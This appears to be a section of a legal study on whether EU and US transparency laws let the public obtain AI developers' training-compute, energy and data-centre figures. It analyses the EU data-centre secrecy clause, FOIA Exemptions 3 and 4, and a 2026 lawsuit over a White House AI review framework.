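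A company can't require an EU institution to presume that a document is confidential. In *PTC Therapeutics* (2020), a drug maker argued that the European Medicines Agency should have presumed a clinical study report confidential. The Court held that the presumption is optional, and that an institution may instead read the document and release any parts whose disclosure would do no harm.

The courts have had almost no time to consider AI Act files, since the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026. They would probably extend the presumption by analogy to a case that could end in a fine. Only named outside advisers may see the full file in such a case, and that restriction would be pointless if anyone could get the same file through a public-records request. The analogy is much weaker for documents that a developer sends in response to a routine information request. No company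 stands accused at that stage, so there are no special access rights for a public-records request to undermine. The AI Office should therefore have to examine the documents individually, although it might argue that supervision is a kind of investigation from the start.

### A request for one model's training compute

Suppose a researcher wants the exact training compute of the model in the earlier example, 6 × 10^25 FLOP. A request for "everything about the model" would probably be delayed, so the researcher asks only for the developer's notice that the model crossed 10^25 FLOP and the part of its Annex XI documentation on computational resources.

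The AI Office first has to check whether it holds these documents. The right of access covers only documents an institution holds, so if the office never asked for the technical documentation, it has nothing to release except the notice. It also has no duty to write a new document for the requester.

If the office holds the exact total, it asks the developer for its views. The developer replies that a competitor could use the total to estimate the amount of training data. The office would probably accept this argument for a current model, but less readily for an old model or one whose parameter and token counts are already public.

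The researcher then has to name a public interest that outweighs the harm. The best candidate is probably the public's interest in knowing that the Commission applies the 10^25 threshold to everyone. But the Commission's public list of models with systemic risk already serves much of that interest, and the exact total would add little. Someone who suspected that a developer had understated its compute to stay off the list would have a better argument, although by then the figure might be part of an investigation.

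With partial access, the researcher would probably get a copy of the notice with the number blacked out. A range such as "between 10^25 and 10^26" would be more useful, but the office can release a range only if it already has a document containing one. This is another reason for the office to ask developers for a range alongside the exact figure.

If both sides use all the time available, the request, the confirmatory application and an extension for each take 75 working days, or about 15 weeks, before the researcher can go to court. The institution will probably refuse to disclose the exact figure.

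### The stronger right to environmental information

The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty to which the EU is a party, gives the public a right to environmental information. Directive 2003/4 applies the convention to national authorities, and Regulation 1367/2006 applies it to EU institutions by adjusting the ordinary rules on access to documents.

Environmental information includes the state of air, water and land, and "factors" that affect them, such as energy, waste and emissions. Authorities can still protect business secrets, but they must read this exception narrowly and take into account the public interest in disclosure. Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, a blog post by British barristers, describes this as a balancing exercise. If disclosure would do a little commercial harm but the public interest in it is strong, the authority should disclose the information.

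Article 6(1) of Regulation 1367/2006 deems an overriding public interest in disclosure to exist if the information "relates to emissions into the environment". The Commission then can't refuse a request on commercial grounds, however valuable the secret. The one large exception is that the rule does not override the protection of investigations, in particular those into possible breaches of EU law.

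The leading case on what counts as emissions concerns the weedkiller glyphosate. Greenpeace's Dutch arm and the campaign group PAN Europe had asked for documents from the EU's approval of the chemical. The Court of Justice held in 2016 that "emissions" include foreseeable releases from the normal use of a product, not only what comes out of factory chimneys. The public can also get the information it needs to check an authority's assessment of those releases. But the Court added that a link to emissions, even a direct one, is not enough to bring information under the rule, because almost all environmental information would then qualify.

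### Could the energy figure be public if the FLOP total is not?

A requester might be able to use the Aarhus rules to get a model's energy figure, which is also in the Annex XI file, and then estimate from that figure the FLOP total that the Commission had refused to release. No court has ruled on this, so any answer has to be inferred from cases on other subjects.

The energy used to train a model is probably environmental information. The example run uses about 58 gigawatt-hours, enough to have a real effect on the air if power stations burn fuel to supply it. A FLOP total alone is less directly related to the environment, because it counts arithmetic operations and can be converted to energy only with assumptions about the chips.

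The energy figure is much less likely to count as information on emissions. Using 58 gigawatt-hours would cause about 11,600 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions on a grid that emits 200 grams per kilowatt-hour, but about 1,740 tonnes on a mostly nuclear or hydroelectric grid that emits 30 grams. The energy figure does not give the quantity of emissions without the location and source of the power, so the link between them looks like the kind that the Court held to be insufficient. A requester could reply that nobody can check a developer's claims about its carbon footprint without the energy figure. That is true, but the Court was concerned with checking an authority's assessment, and the AI Office does not assess emissions. The requester would have a stronger case if the developer trained the model at a site with its own gas turbines, where energy use and emissions are much more closely linked.

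The energy figure would therefore go through the ordinary balancing exercise. The developer would argue that releasing it would reveal the FLOP total, which is partly true. A rival who correctly guessed the chips' speed and power draw could calculate the total, but one who knew only that the speed was between 2 × 10^14 and 6 × 10^14 operations per second could only narrow it to between 3 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^25 FLOP. That range would still reveal something about the total, but much less than the exact number would. The rival's estimate would be more precise if the developer had estimated its energy use from its compute, as Annex XI allows, and the rival could guess the method.

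On balance, a request for the energy figure has a better chance than a request for the FLOP total, though probably not a good one while the model is new. A rounded figure, such as 60 gigawatt-hours instead of 58.3, would be easier to get because it is slightly less useful to a competitor but just as useful to someone concerned about the climate. If the AI Office opened an investigation into the model, even the emissions rule would no longer guarantee access.

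### What the data-centre database collects

People have already tested these rules on data centres. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report to a European database every year. A delegated regulation is a law that the Commission makes under powers granted by a higher law, here the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023.

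Operators report each site's name, owner, location, type and opening date. They also report the power demand of the installed equipment, the floor area, the total energy consumption and the computing equipment's share of it, with energy from back-up generators measured separately. Other indicators cover water, waste heat, renewable energy and data traffic. Each government can see the entries for its own territory and the Commission can see all of them, but the public can see only totals for each country and for the EU.

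The database does not contain training compute, but a rival could use its energy figures to estimate the size of an AI developer's cluster. A site that uses 350 gigawatt-hours in a year draws an average of about 40 megawatts. That could run roughly 28,500 AI chips all year if the site contained nothing else and each chip drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling. A rival would have to allow for idle chips and other equipment, but could still tell a medium-sized cluster from a very large one.

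### Microsoft's amendment

Article 5(5) of the regulation requires the Commission and national governments to "keep confidential all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres". It also classes this information as affecting operators' commercial interests for the purposes of both Regulation 1049/2001 and the directive on environmental information. According to recital 12, in the explanatory part of the law, the Commission considered it necessary to keep the reported figures confidential because the Energy Efficiency Directive exempts trade secrets from publication and says that the database should be public "on an aggregated level".

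Neither premise fully supports that conclusion. An exemption for trade secrets implies that some of the information is not secret, and a decision to publish totals does not by itself rule out releasing a particular figure on request.

*How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026), an investigation for the journalists' group Investigate Europe, traced the origin of this clause. The Commission's draft of December 2023 said only that the data would be published in aggregated form. In early 2024, Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, proposed identical new articles to make all information on individual data centres confidential. The final text of March 2024 included the proposed wording almost word for word. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*, based on joint research with the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory,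 found the same for recital 12.

The two submissions were among more than a hundred that the Commission received. Landmark Chambers points out that the Commission did not adopt some of the other changes Microsoft and DigitalEurope wanted, which makes it harder to argue that they dictated the law. Judging by its wording, though, this clause almost certainly came from their submissions.

Microsoft gave commercial and security reasons, quoted by Landmark Chambers. It argued that figures on electricity use and data traffic would show competitors which markets were growing and where to invest. It said attackers could use a site's total bandwidth to estimate how much traffic would overwhelm it, and frequent traffic data to see whether an attack was working. Microsoft was also worried about discreet sites that hold government data. It said competitors and campaign groups might otherwise get the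 figures through access requests. DigitalEurope made the same point, according to AlgorithmWatch.

These reasons are stronger for some figures than for others. The bandwidth argument is specific and believable, and the investment argument is somewhat persuasive for a new site in a growing market. Neither justifies keeping a data centre's annual water use secret, since that figure is of little use to an attacker and not much more to a competitor. The clause still treats water, bandwidth and floor area alike. It also relies only on commercial interests, although the security argument was stronger for some of the data.

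The Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. An official who spoke anonymously said the Commission had analysed many comments on the topic and adopted a text that reflected them. People close to the matter gave a more practical reason, saying operators might stop reporting, despite their legal duty, if the Commission published figures for each site. Many operators have withheld data they regard as business confidential, according to the Uptime Institute, a data-centre research and certification body. But they did so even though the confidentiality clause was already in force, and only about a third of eligible sites had reported.

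### Is the clause lawful?

Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could break EU transparency rules. Jerzy Jendrośka, who spent 19 years on the committee that oversees the Aarhus Convention, could not recall a comparable case in two decades. Luc Lavrysen, a former president of Belgium's Constitutional Court, called the clause a clear violation. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam accepted that some of the data might deserve protection but wanted authorities to decide case by case.

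The case law supports Irion's view. In C-266/09, a 2010 Dutch case about pesticide residues, the Court of Justice held that authorities must weigh the interests in each case when someone requests environmental information. Legislators may set general criteria to help them, but these can't replace examining the specific request. The Aarhus Convention's Compliance Committee similarly found that Slovakia had broken the convention because its nuclear regulator had listed whole categories of information that officials could never release. It is difficult to see why a blanket rule would be acceptable for a data centre's water bill when it was unacceptable for nuclear plants, where secrecy has an obvious safety purpose.

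The Commission can argue that the convention protects commercial information only "where such confidentiality is protected by law", and that Article 5(5) is such a law. One could also read the clause as settling only whether disclosure would affect commercial interests. Officials would still have to ask whether the public interest outweighed those interests, because the clause refers to Article 4(2) of Regulation 1049/2001, which contains the public-interest test. On this reading, the clause might be compatible with C-266/09.

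The Commission's conduct suggests that it does not read the clause this way. Schmidt and Joyner reported that in early 2025 a senior official reminded national authorities by email that they were "obliged to keep confidential" all information on individual data centres. In the email, the official encouraged them to refuse requests and left no obvious room for balancing.

AlgorithmWatch also argues that the delegated regulation contradicts the directive that authorises it, which a delegated regulation can't legally do. The directive makes publication the rule and secrecy the exception, and the clause reverses this for every individual site. Two recitals in the Commission's regulation still say that an operator should "make public" the information for each of its data centres. Article 5(5) binds only the authorities, so it doesn't prevent operators from publishing their own figures or national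 governments from requiring them to. AlgorithmWatch says that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the lobby group Bitkom have asked for the same secrecy at national level in Germany, citing harmonisation with EU law.

On the whole, the scholars have the better argument against the clause as the Commission applies it. A court could still uphold the clause by adopting the narrower reading, but the Commission would then have to start weighing each request.

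### The refused requests

The Commission refused a first request for the data from Papaevangelou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, citing Article 5(5). In February 2026 Papaevangelou tried again, asking for the 2023 and 2024 figures with the names of sites and operators replaced by numbers. The request covered energy, water and waste heat for every reporting data centre in Greece, and for the rest of the EU if possible. Papaevangelou pointed out that Greece suffers from extreme water stress.

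This was a clever way to use partial access, because a business secret is worth less if nobody knows whose it is. It may not work as well for a small country. If Greece has only a few large data centres, someone who knows the approximate capacity of each could match the numbers to the sites. Figures for the whole EU would be harder to match, though the largest AI data centres might still stand out.

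Papaevangelou made two legal arguments. The first, that a delegated regulation can't override the access laws that Parliament and the Council adopted, seems sound. The second, which relied on the emissions rule and the glyphosate judgment, is weaker for most of this data, because water consumption is not an emission and total electricity use has the same problem as the energy figure for a model. It applies best to the database's figure for energy from back-up generators. These usually burn diesel on site, so the figure is close to a measure of local air pollution.

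The Commission extended its deadline from 16 March to 9 April because it had to consult several departments. After it replied, Papaevangelou thanked it for the detail and mentioned deciding whether "to seek further action", which suggests that the Commission did not release the full dataset.

In September 2026 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports announced a complaint to the Aarhus Compliance Committee over the withheld figures (*Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee*, 2026). The committee can't strike down an EU law, and its cases tend to take years, but its findings can influence EU law. The EU amended Regulation 1367/2006 in 2021 after the committee found that it gave the public too little access to justice. A requester who wants a binding answer would have to challenge a refusal in the General Court and argue that Article 5(5) is invalid.

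### What the 2026 revision changed

The Commission was already revising the rules when 35 members of the European Parliament wrote to Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, on 19 May 2026. They asked the Commission to "delete Microsoft's amendment", arguing that the clause did not strike the required balance between business confidentiality and the public interest (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). They were particularly worried because the Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five years.

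The revision creates a public label for each data centre, similar to the energy label on a refrigerator. The March 2026 draft kept Article 5(5) but made an exception for information on the label (DLA Piper, *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*, 2026). Everything else about an individual site would stay confidential. The draft also dropped the data-traffic indicators, one of Microsoft's main security concerns, so operators would no longer have to report them.

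The Commission published the final version on 21 September, and Parliament and the Council then had two months to object, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The secrecy clause seems to have remained despite the MEPs' letter. WeMove Europe's *Write to MEPs* (2026), a campaign page that appeared after the final version, still urged people to ask their representatives to reject the law because of Article 5(5).

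Unless either institution blocked the law, the first labels are due by 15 August 2027. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes their contents, based on the July draft. Each site gets a grade from A to G for power and another for water. The power grade depends on total energy use divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment, so a site that wastes little on cooling gets an A. The water grade depends on litres of water per kilowatt-hour of computing. The label also covers the site's energy sources, whether it can adjust its demand to help the grid, and whether it is ready to reuse waste heat.

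Both grades measure efficiency, so neither reveals a site's size. A data centre that uses 0.3 litres of water per kilowatt-hour gets the same water grade whether its equipment consumes 40 gigawatt-hours a year or 400, but it uses 12 million litres a year in the first case and 120 million in the second. A developer has little reason to worry about the grades, since a rival can't work out a chip count from them. A neighbour who wants to know how much water the site uses would still have to request the total, and Article 5(5) would still require officials to refuse.

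## The trade-secret exemption in the US Freedom of Information Act

Once a US federal agency holds a developer's compute data, such as the total FLOP used to train a model, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966 determines who else can get it. Anyone, including a foreign rival, can request the data without giving a reason. The agency must release the records unless one of nine exemptions applies, and if the requester sues, the agency must prove that one does.

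Companies rely mainly on Exemption 4. Its first branch protects trade secrets, and its second protects privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from a person. Neither branch has a public-interest override like the one in EU law, so showing that the public badly needs a figure does not help a requester if the figure qualifies for the exemption.

Suppose the developer of the 6 × 10^25 FLOP model voluntarily gives that total to the Commerce Department while officials review the model before its release, and a journalist then requests it from the department. This case differs from a request for answers to the department's mandatory 2024 survey, which a separate withholding statute also protects.

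### Trade secrets in the narrow sense

Until 1983, nearly all courts treated anything that gave a company a competitive advantage as a trade secret. That year, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, adopted a much narrower definition for FOIA cases. Under this definition, according to the US Department of Justice's guide to Exemption 4, a trade secret must be a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device for making or processing goods. It must also result from innovation or substantial effort and relate directly to the production process. The Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court, later adopted the same definition, reasoning that the broader one would leave nothing for the exemption's other branch to cover.

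Judges have accepted the quantity of menthol in each brand of cigarette and the blueprints of an aircraft first built in 1935 as trade secrets. They have rejected trade-secret claims for the size and quality of an ore deposit and for the features and performance of airbags, which describe the finished product.

A FLOP total alone probably fails the test. A developer could compare it to the menthol, since both are quantities of something that went into a product. But the quantity of menthol gives a rival part of the recipe, whereas a rival who learns that training took 6 × 10^25 operations still has to work out what those operations were. A chip count probably fails too, because it describes the size of the facility. The developer would have a much better claim for a document that broke the compute down by training stage and listed the data used in each, which comes close to a formula, or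 for a cluster's wiring plan, which is a kind of blueprint.

Most compute figures therefore have to qualify under the second branch.

### Is a compute figure commercial?

Courts give "commercial" its ordinary meaning, and agencies have usually met that standard easily. One judge called information on oil and gas reserves "obviously commercial". Other judges accepted as commercial a bank's internal procedures and the fact that a particular refinery had applied for an exemption from fuel rules. A non-profit can also have commercial information, although the D.C. Circuit refused to treat an academic scientist's research design as commercial. A university that trained a model purely for research might have the same difficulty getting its FLOP total treated as commercial.

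Judges have rejected the argument that all information connected with a business is commercial, and have held that embarrassment is not a commercial harm. In one case, an airline's records of medical emergencies on its flights did not qualify as commercial, because the emergencies only happened to occur on a commercial flight.

Two recent appeals decisions read "commercial" more strictly. In 2023, the D.C. Circuit considered the names of contractors that supplied the government with a drug for executions. It held that the government had not shown the names were commercial by describing what might happen to the contractors if it released them, because information must be commercial "in and of itself". In July 2025, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and most of the western states, held that reports in which federal contractors count their employees by race, sex and type of job were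 not commercial, because such a headcount does not describe an exchange of goods or services, or the making of a profit.

After these decisions, a developer can't prove that its FLOP total is commercial by showing that a rival could use it to estimate the amount of training data, because that argument is about the consequences of release. The developer should instead explain that the total measures how much of an expensive input the company used to make a product it sells. A court that accepts the size of an oil reserve as commercial information would probably accept the FLOP total too.

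FOIA lets people sue where they live, so a journalist in San Francisco might still sue in the Ninth Circuit and argue that a count of arithmetic operations does not describe a purchase, particularly if the developer trained the model on its own chips. The argument is weaker for a chip count or an electricity total, which record things the company bought. It is strongest for material that often accompanies compute data, such as a description of the company's safety procedures. In 2021 a New York judge declined to treat information about Volkswagen's compliance programme as commercial, because the government had not shown that the information was closely connected to things like sales figures.

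### Where the information came from

The second element is that the agency obtained the information "from a person". Companies, state governments and foreign government agencies all count as persons. The exemption can also protect the commercial interests of someone other than the supplier. The FLOP total could therefore still qualify if the EU's AI Office shared it with the Commerce Department under Article 78(5) of the AI Act. A cloud provider's report on how many chips its customer rents could also qualify. US federal agencies don't count as persons, so a figure for a model that a federal laboratory trained itself would not qualify.

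Exemption 4 is hardest to apply to analyses that agencies write themselves. It does not cover information that the government generates, but it still covers a government summary or reworking of a company's information. The Department of Justice cites a case in which the Labor Department calculated a ratio from numbers supplied by employers, and the court treated the ratio as the employers' information. Another court protected the Federal Aviation Administration's comments on Boeing documents because readers could have used the comments to work out what Boeing had submitted.

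Courts have ruled the other way when officials produced something new. In the 1960s, the Veterans Administration tested hearing aids with its own staff and equipment. A court held that the agency had obtained only the hearing aids from the manufacturers, so the test results were the government's. In 1999, a court refused to let the health department withhold an audit under Exemption 4 because the audit went beyond summarising what the department had received and contained its own analysis.

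These cases make it fairly predictable which information in a file on an AI model would count as the developer's. If the developer reports 42 million chip-hours and an official multiplies them by the chip's speed to get 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the result is the developer's information in another form. If the official estimates the same total from satellite photographs of the data centre and published chip specifications, nothing in the estimate came from the developer, and Exemption 4 should not apply. The results of the government's own tests on the model resemble the hearing-aid results.

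The case is harder if the official's estimate combines the developer's confidential chip count with the government's own measurement of how efficiently the chips run. If the measurement is public, a reader could divide the estimate by it to recover the chip count, so the court would probably protect the estimate for the same reason as the comments on Boeing. An agency that wants to publish its own compute estimates should therefore build them from public sources and document that it did so.

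Government analysis that falls outside Exemption 4 may still be withheld under Exemption 5, which protects many internal deliberations. Exemption 5 also includes a limited privilege for commercial information that the government generates, mostly while awarding contracts.

### What the Supreme Court changed in 2019

For 45 years, the word "confidential" was the hardest part of Exemption 4. In 1974, the D.C. Circuit held in *National Parks* that commercial information was confidential only if its release would either impair the government's ability to get such information in future or cause substantial harm to the supplier's competitive position. In 1992, the same court created an easier test for information that companies submitted voluntarily, which was confidential if the company did not customarily release it to the public.

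The Supreme Court replaced the harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much money each shop took in food stamps. After a trial, the judge found that releasing the figures might cause some competitive harm but not substantial harm, and ordered disclosure. The department accepted the ruling, but a supermarket trade group took over the appeal and won. The Supreme Court gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning of private or secret, since no dictionary or early case mentioned substantial competitive harm. Information qualifies as confidential at least where its owner "customarily and actually" treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

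The change matters most for figures that companies have to report. Before 2019, an agency that had required a developer to report its training compute would have had to show that releasing the total was likely to cause substantial harm, and it might well have failed to show this for a three-year-old model. Now the agency can meet this element by showing that the developer still keeps the number private. American law also has no equivalent of the EU courts' presumption that business information loses its secrecy after five years. A court protected the blueprints of the 1935 aircraft when they were more than sixty years old, although the requester conceded that they still had commercial value.

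The agency needs evidence of how the company treats the figure, not just a general impression of how the industry behaves. Courts look at who inside the company can see it, whether documents carry confidentiality markings, whether staff and contractors sign confidentiality agreements, and whether the information is already public. In one case, a judge disregarded most of the companies' written objections because nobody had notarised them or signed them under penalty of perjury.

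A developer's past disclosures could weaken its claim to the exemption. Meta, for example, published the training compute of Llama 3.1. If it later gave an agency the total for a newer model and called it confidential, a requester could argue that the company does not "customarily" keep such figures private. Meta could reply that it had changed its policy. A court would probably accept this if the company had consistently kept its recent totals secret, but would be less likely to if it had withheld only one total without explanation.

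### Does the government have to promise secrecy?

In *Argus Leader*, the government had long promised retailers that it would keep their figures private, so the Supreme Court did not have to decide whether the exemption requires such a promise. Lower courts have not settled the question either. Judges at the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. generally treat the lack of a promise as one factor among several. Some judges elsewhere have assumed that a promise is required and then found that one existed. The promise may be implied from the circumstances.

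Courts agree much more on what happens when an agency tells companies that it will publish their answers. The answers then lose their confidentiality. Even a weaker warning can be enough. In 2021 a judge in California read a loan form's mention of FOIA and the Privacy Act as a warning that the government might disclose the information in some circumstances, and found no assurance of privacy.

The wording of the form used to collect data therefore matters. An agency that collected FLOP totals on a form with the usual notice that "responses may be subject to FOIA" could weaken its own case for withholding them. It could avoid this by stating which answers it expects to keep private and which it intends to publish. The developer can strengthen the case for withholding by requesting confidential treatment in its covering letter, since an agency that accepts the figure without objecting has at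 least arguably given an implied assurance of confidentiality.

### The separate test of foreseeable harm

*Argus Leader* removed harm from the definition of "confidential", but a 2016 amendment to the Act had already added a separate harm test. An agency may withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. The amendment did not apply to the newspaper's request, which was several years older.

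Courts disagree about what interest Exemption 4 protects. In a 2019 case about defence contractors, a judge in northern California held that it protects privacy itself. On this view, the harm test adds nothing, because disclosure always destroys privacy. The trial court in Washington, by contrast, requires the agency to explain how release would harm the purpose of the exemption, for example by causing "genuine harm" to the company's economic or business interests and so discouraging others from submitting similar information. The words "genuine harm" come from Justice Breyer's partial dissent in *Argus Leader*. In a 2022 case about a drug company's clinical data, the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, also held that the protected interests are commercial and financial.

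The second view is more convincing, because Congress is unlikely to have added a test that every confidential document passes automatically. This view could also allow the release of old or uninformative figures. While the model is new, the Commerce Department could meet the test for the example total by showing what a rival could calculate from it, but it would have more trouble doing so after three years. The test is still easier to meet than the old one, because the harm need not be substantial.

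The department could plausibly argue that releasing a compute total that a developer volunteered would discourage future submissions, since developers are free to stop providing them. That argument would be harder to make about a figure that the law requires developers to report.

### How the Trade Secrets Act turns permission into a duty

FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but do not require it to. The Supreme Court established this in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), after Chrysler tried to stop the government from releasing reports on the make-up of the company's workforce. The Court held that Chrysler could not use Exemption 4 to block the release, because FOIA is a disclosure law and gives companies no right to secrecy.

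Chrysler's second argument was based on the Trade Secrets Act. This criminal law forbids federal employees to disclose a wide range of business information that they learn in their work, unless another law authorises them to. An employee who breaks it can be fined, imprisoned for up to a year, or both, and must lose their job. The Court held that companies can't sue under this act, but can use the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, to challenge an agency's decision to release information. A judge can then stop the release if it would violate the Trade Secrets Act.

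In 1987 the D.C. Circuit held that the Trade Secrets Act covers at least everything in FOIA's Exemption 4. The Commerce Department therefore has almost no discretion over whether to release the developer's FLOP total. If the total qualifies for the exemption, the department must not release it unless some other law authorises the release, even if an official thinks it should be public. If the total doesn't qualify under this or any other exemption, FOIA requires its release, and that requirement provides the legal authorisation needed under the Trade Secrets Act.

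The two laws also give officials an incentive to withhold a company's figures. Withholding a figure by mistake may cost the agency some legal fees, while releasing one by mistake is, at least in theory, a crime under the Trade Secrets Act, although prosecutions are very rare.

The government can also argue that the Trade Secrets Act excuses it from the harm test for everything in Exemption 4, because the 2016 amendment lifts that test where another law prohibits disclosure. This would make the test pointless for business information, and the courts in Washington and New York have applied it to Exemption 4 regardless.

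### How a request proceeds

A 1987 executive order from President Reagan directs agencies to let companies mark information as confidential when they submit it, and to notify the companies before releasing it. The developer should mark the FLOP total itself rather than every page of the submission.

When the journalist's request arrives, the Commerce Department has 20 working days to decide, and can take ten more in unusual circumstances. In practice, requests often take much longer. If the department is considering releasing the total, it notifies the developer and gives it a chance to object, usually within a short deadline set by the department's rules. It doesn't have to notify the developer if it has already decided to withhold the total. The department only has to notify whoever submitted the information, so a developer might not hear about the request if its cloud provider or a foreign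 regulator supplied the total.

The developer's objection should contain a sworn statement about who can see the total and what a competitor could learn from it. The department then makes its own decision. If it rejects the objection, it has to explain why in writing and give the developer time to go to court before the release.

An exemption rarely covers a whole document. The department has to release any part it can reasonably separate from the protected part. The journalist might receive the developer's letter with only the FLOP total blacked out. As in the EU, officials would give a range only if one already appeared in the file.

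If the department refuses, the journalist can appeal within the department and then sue. In court the department has to produce a *Vaughn* index, which describes each withheld record and gives the reason for withholding it. The judge reviews the decision from scratch and can read the records privately.

A company that sues to prevent a release (a reverse-FOIA case) gets a less generous review. The judge normally looks only at the material the department had when it decided, and overturns the decision only if it was unlawful or unreasonable. The developer therefore can't save its best evidence for court. A company can also join a requester's lawsuit to defend the secrecy of its own information, as the supermarket trade group did in *Argus Leader*.

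### The White House's AI framework

A lawsuit about AI, though not about compute figures, is now testing several of these rules. On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to create a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), developers would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to a model, and selected "trusted partners" could then use it before the public. In early August, an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished but would not say what was in it. The official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

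The non-profit group Protect Democracy sent requests to four agencies on 7 August. In its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), the group asked for the framework's text and legal basis, and the names of companies that had joined or might join. It also asked for the terms, participants and legal basis of GOLD EAGLE, a new government clearinghouse that collects reports of software vulnerabilities. The group did not request anyone's training compute, and its complaint expressly excluded the classified benchmarks and thresholds that determine which models the framework covers.

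Protect Democracy wanted the agencies to respond quickly because new models were going through the review every few weeks, but the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote that it would need more than 20 days. The White House science office refused to accept a request sent as an attachment and asked for the text in the body of an email. The Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau had not acknowledged the requests by the end of August, according to a sworn statement by the group's lawyer, *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (El-Mallawany, 2026). Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked the court to order faster processing.

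The science office soon released 132 pages but redacted nearly everything in them (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 15 September the group narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the identities of the trusted partners, the terms the government gave companies joining GOLD EAGLE, and the legal authority for both programmes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes an agreement between the two sides that month.

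On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, 60 pages in all. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises its *Vaughn* index:

| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (withholding statute), 5 (internal advice) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | 5 |
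| 28 emails and letters to AI developers that identify trusted partners | 46 | 1, 3, 4 |

The government did not claim Exemption 4 for the framework, presumably because officials wrote it. The main obstacle to withholding the framework may be the August statement that it was unclassified. Exemption 1 covers only properly classified information, so the court will probably want to know when and why the government classified the framework.

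The government claims Exemption 4 for the names of the trusted partners, which it argues come from confidential customer lists that AI developers submitted. A customer list is ordinary commercial information, which should distinguish it from the contractors' names in the 2023 case. A 2015 ruling also helps the government, because it allowed the Department of Homeland Security to withhold the names of companies in a pilot security programme. Those names had come from the companies, even though they appeared in the department's internal emails.

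The difficulty is that the records show which partners the government itself decided to clear. In the refinery case mentioned above, the judge held that a refinery's status as an applicant came from the refinery, but did not extend this to the outcome of its application. Protect Democracy could argue that an approved partner's status is likewise an outcome. The government's best reply is that it can't release the list without naming the developers' customers. The court might accept that for customers who have kept their access quiet, but the argument would be hard to defend for any who have announced it. The government would then have to explain why it could not separate the announced names from the rest.

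A ruling on this point would help show how Exemption 4 applies when officials base a decision on information from AI developers, including compute data. But the government has also claimed Exemptions 1 and 3 for the same records, and if either succeeds, the judge need not consider Exemption 4. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of the claims by 6 November.

The secrecy of the framework makes other records harder to request. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the public still doesn't know which models the framework covers. The government also hasn't said whether developers must report their training compute during the review. If they do, any promise of confidentiality in the unpublished text would support withholding those figures, and a requester would have to challenge that promise without having read it.

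## Confidentiality in US industrial surveys and export-control filings

Even if the White House's framework promises developers confidentiality, that promise would only be one factor in the government's favour in an Exemption 4 case. Congress can protect companies more firmly by adding a secrecy clause to the law under which an agency collects information. The Commerce Department has two sources of compute data covered by such clauses: the survey it sent to AI developers in 2024 and the filings of companies that export AI chips. If a court accepts the clause, it doesn't have to decide whether a figure is commercial or whether releasing it would hurt anyone.

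### What makes a law a withholding statute

FOIA's Exemption 3 covers records that another federal statute protects from disclosure. To qualify, the statute must leave officials no discretion over whether to withhold, set particular criteria for withholding, or identify particular types of material to withhold. A statute passed after October 2009 must also specifically cite Exemption 3.

In *FAA v. Robertson* (1975), the Supreme Court accepted an aviation law under Exemption 3 that let the regulator withhold almost any report if a company objected and the regulator thought the public interest did not require its release. Congress tightened the Exemption 3 test the next year, and a law that vague would probably fail it today. The D.C. Circuit held in 1987 that the Trade Secrets Act fails the test because it covers a vast range of business information and gives officials no real guidance on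 what to withhold. The Commerce Department therefore can't avoid the requirements of Exemption 4 by citing the Trade Secrets Act under Exemption 3.

In an Exemption 3 case, the judge asks whether the statute qualifies and whether the record falls within it. The foreseeable-harm test that Congress added in 2016 does not apply.

Before the *Argus Leader* case reached the Supreme Court, the Department of Agriculture had relied on Exemption 3, citing a statute that protects information shops submit when they apply to accept food stamps. In 2014 the Eighth Circuit held that this statute did not cover the shops' food-stamp revenue, because the shops had not submitted those figures as applicants. The department then had to rely on Exemption 4. An agency that wants to withhold a FLOP total under Exemption 3 must likewise show that it obtained the total through a process that the statute covers.

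### Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act

The 2024 survey relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which gives the President the power to question companies. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, requires the government to first define the purpose of an inquiry and confirm that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. A company that wilfully refuses to answer can be fined up to $10,000, and the people responsible can go to prison for up to a year.

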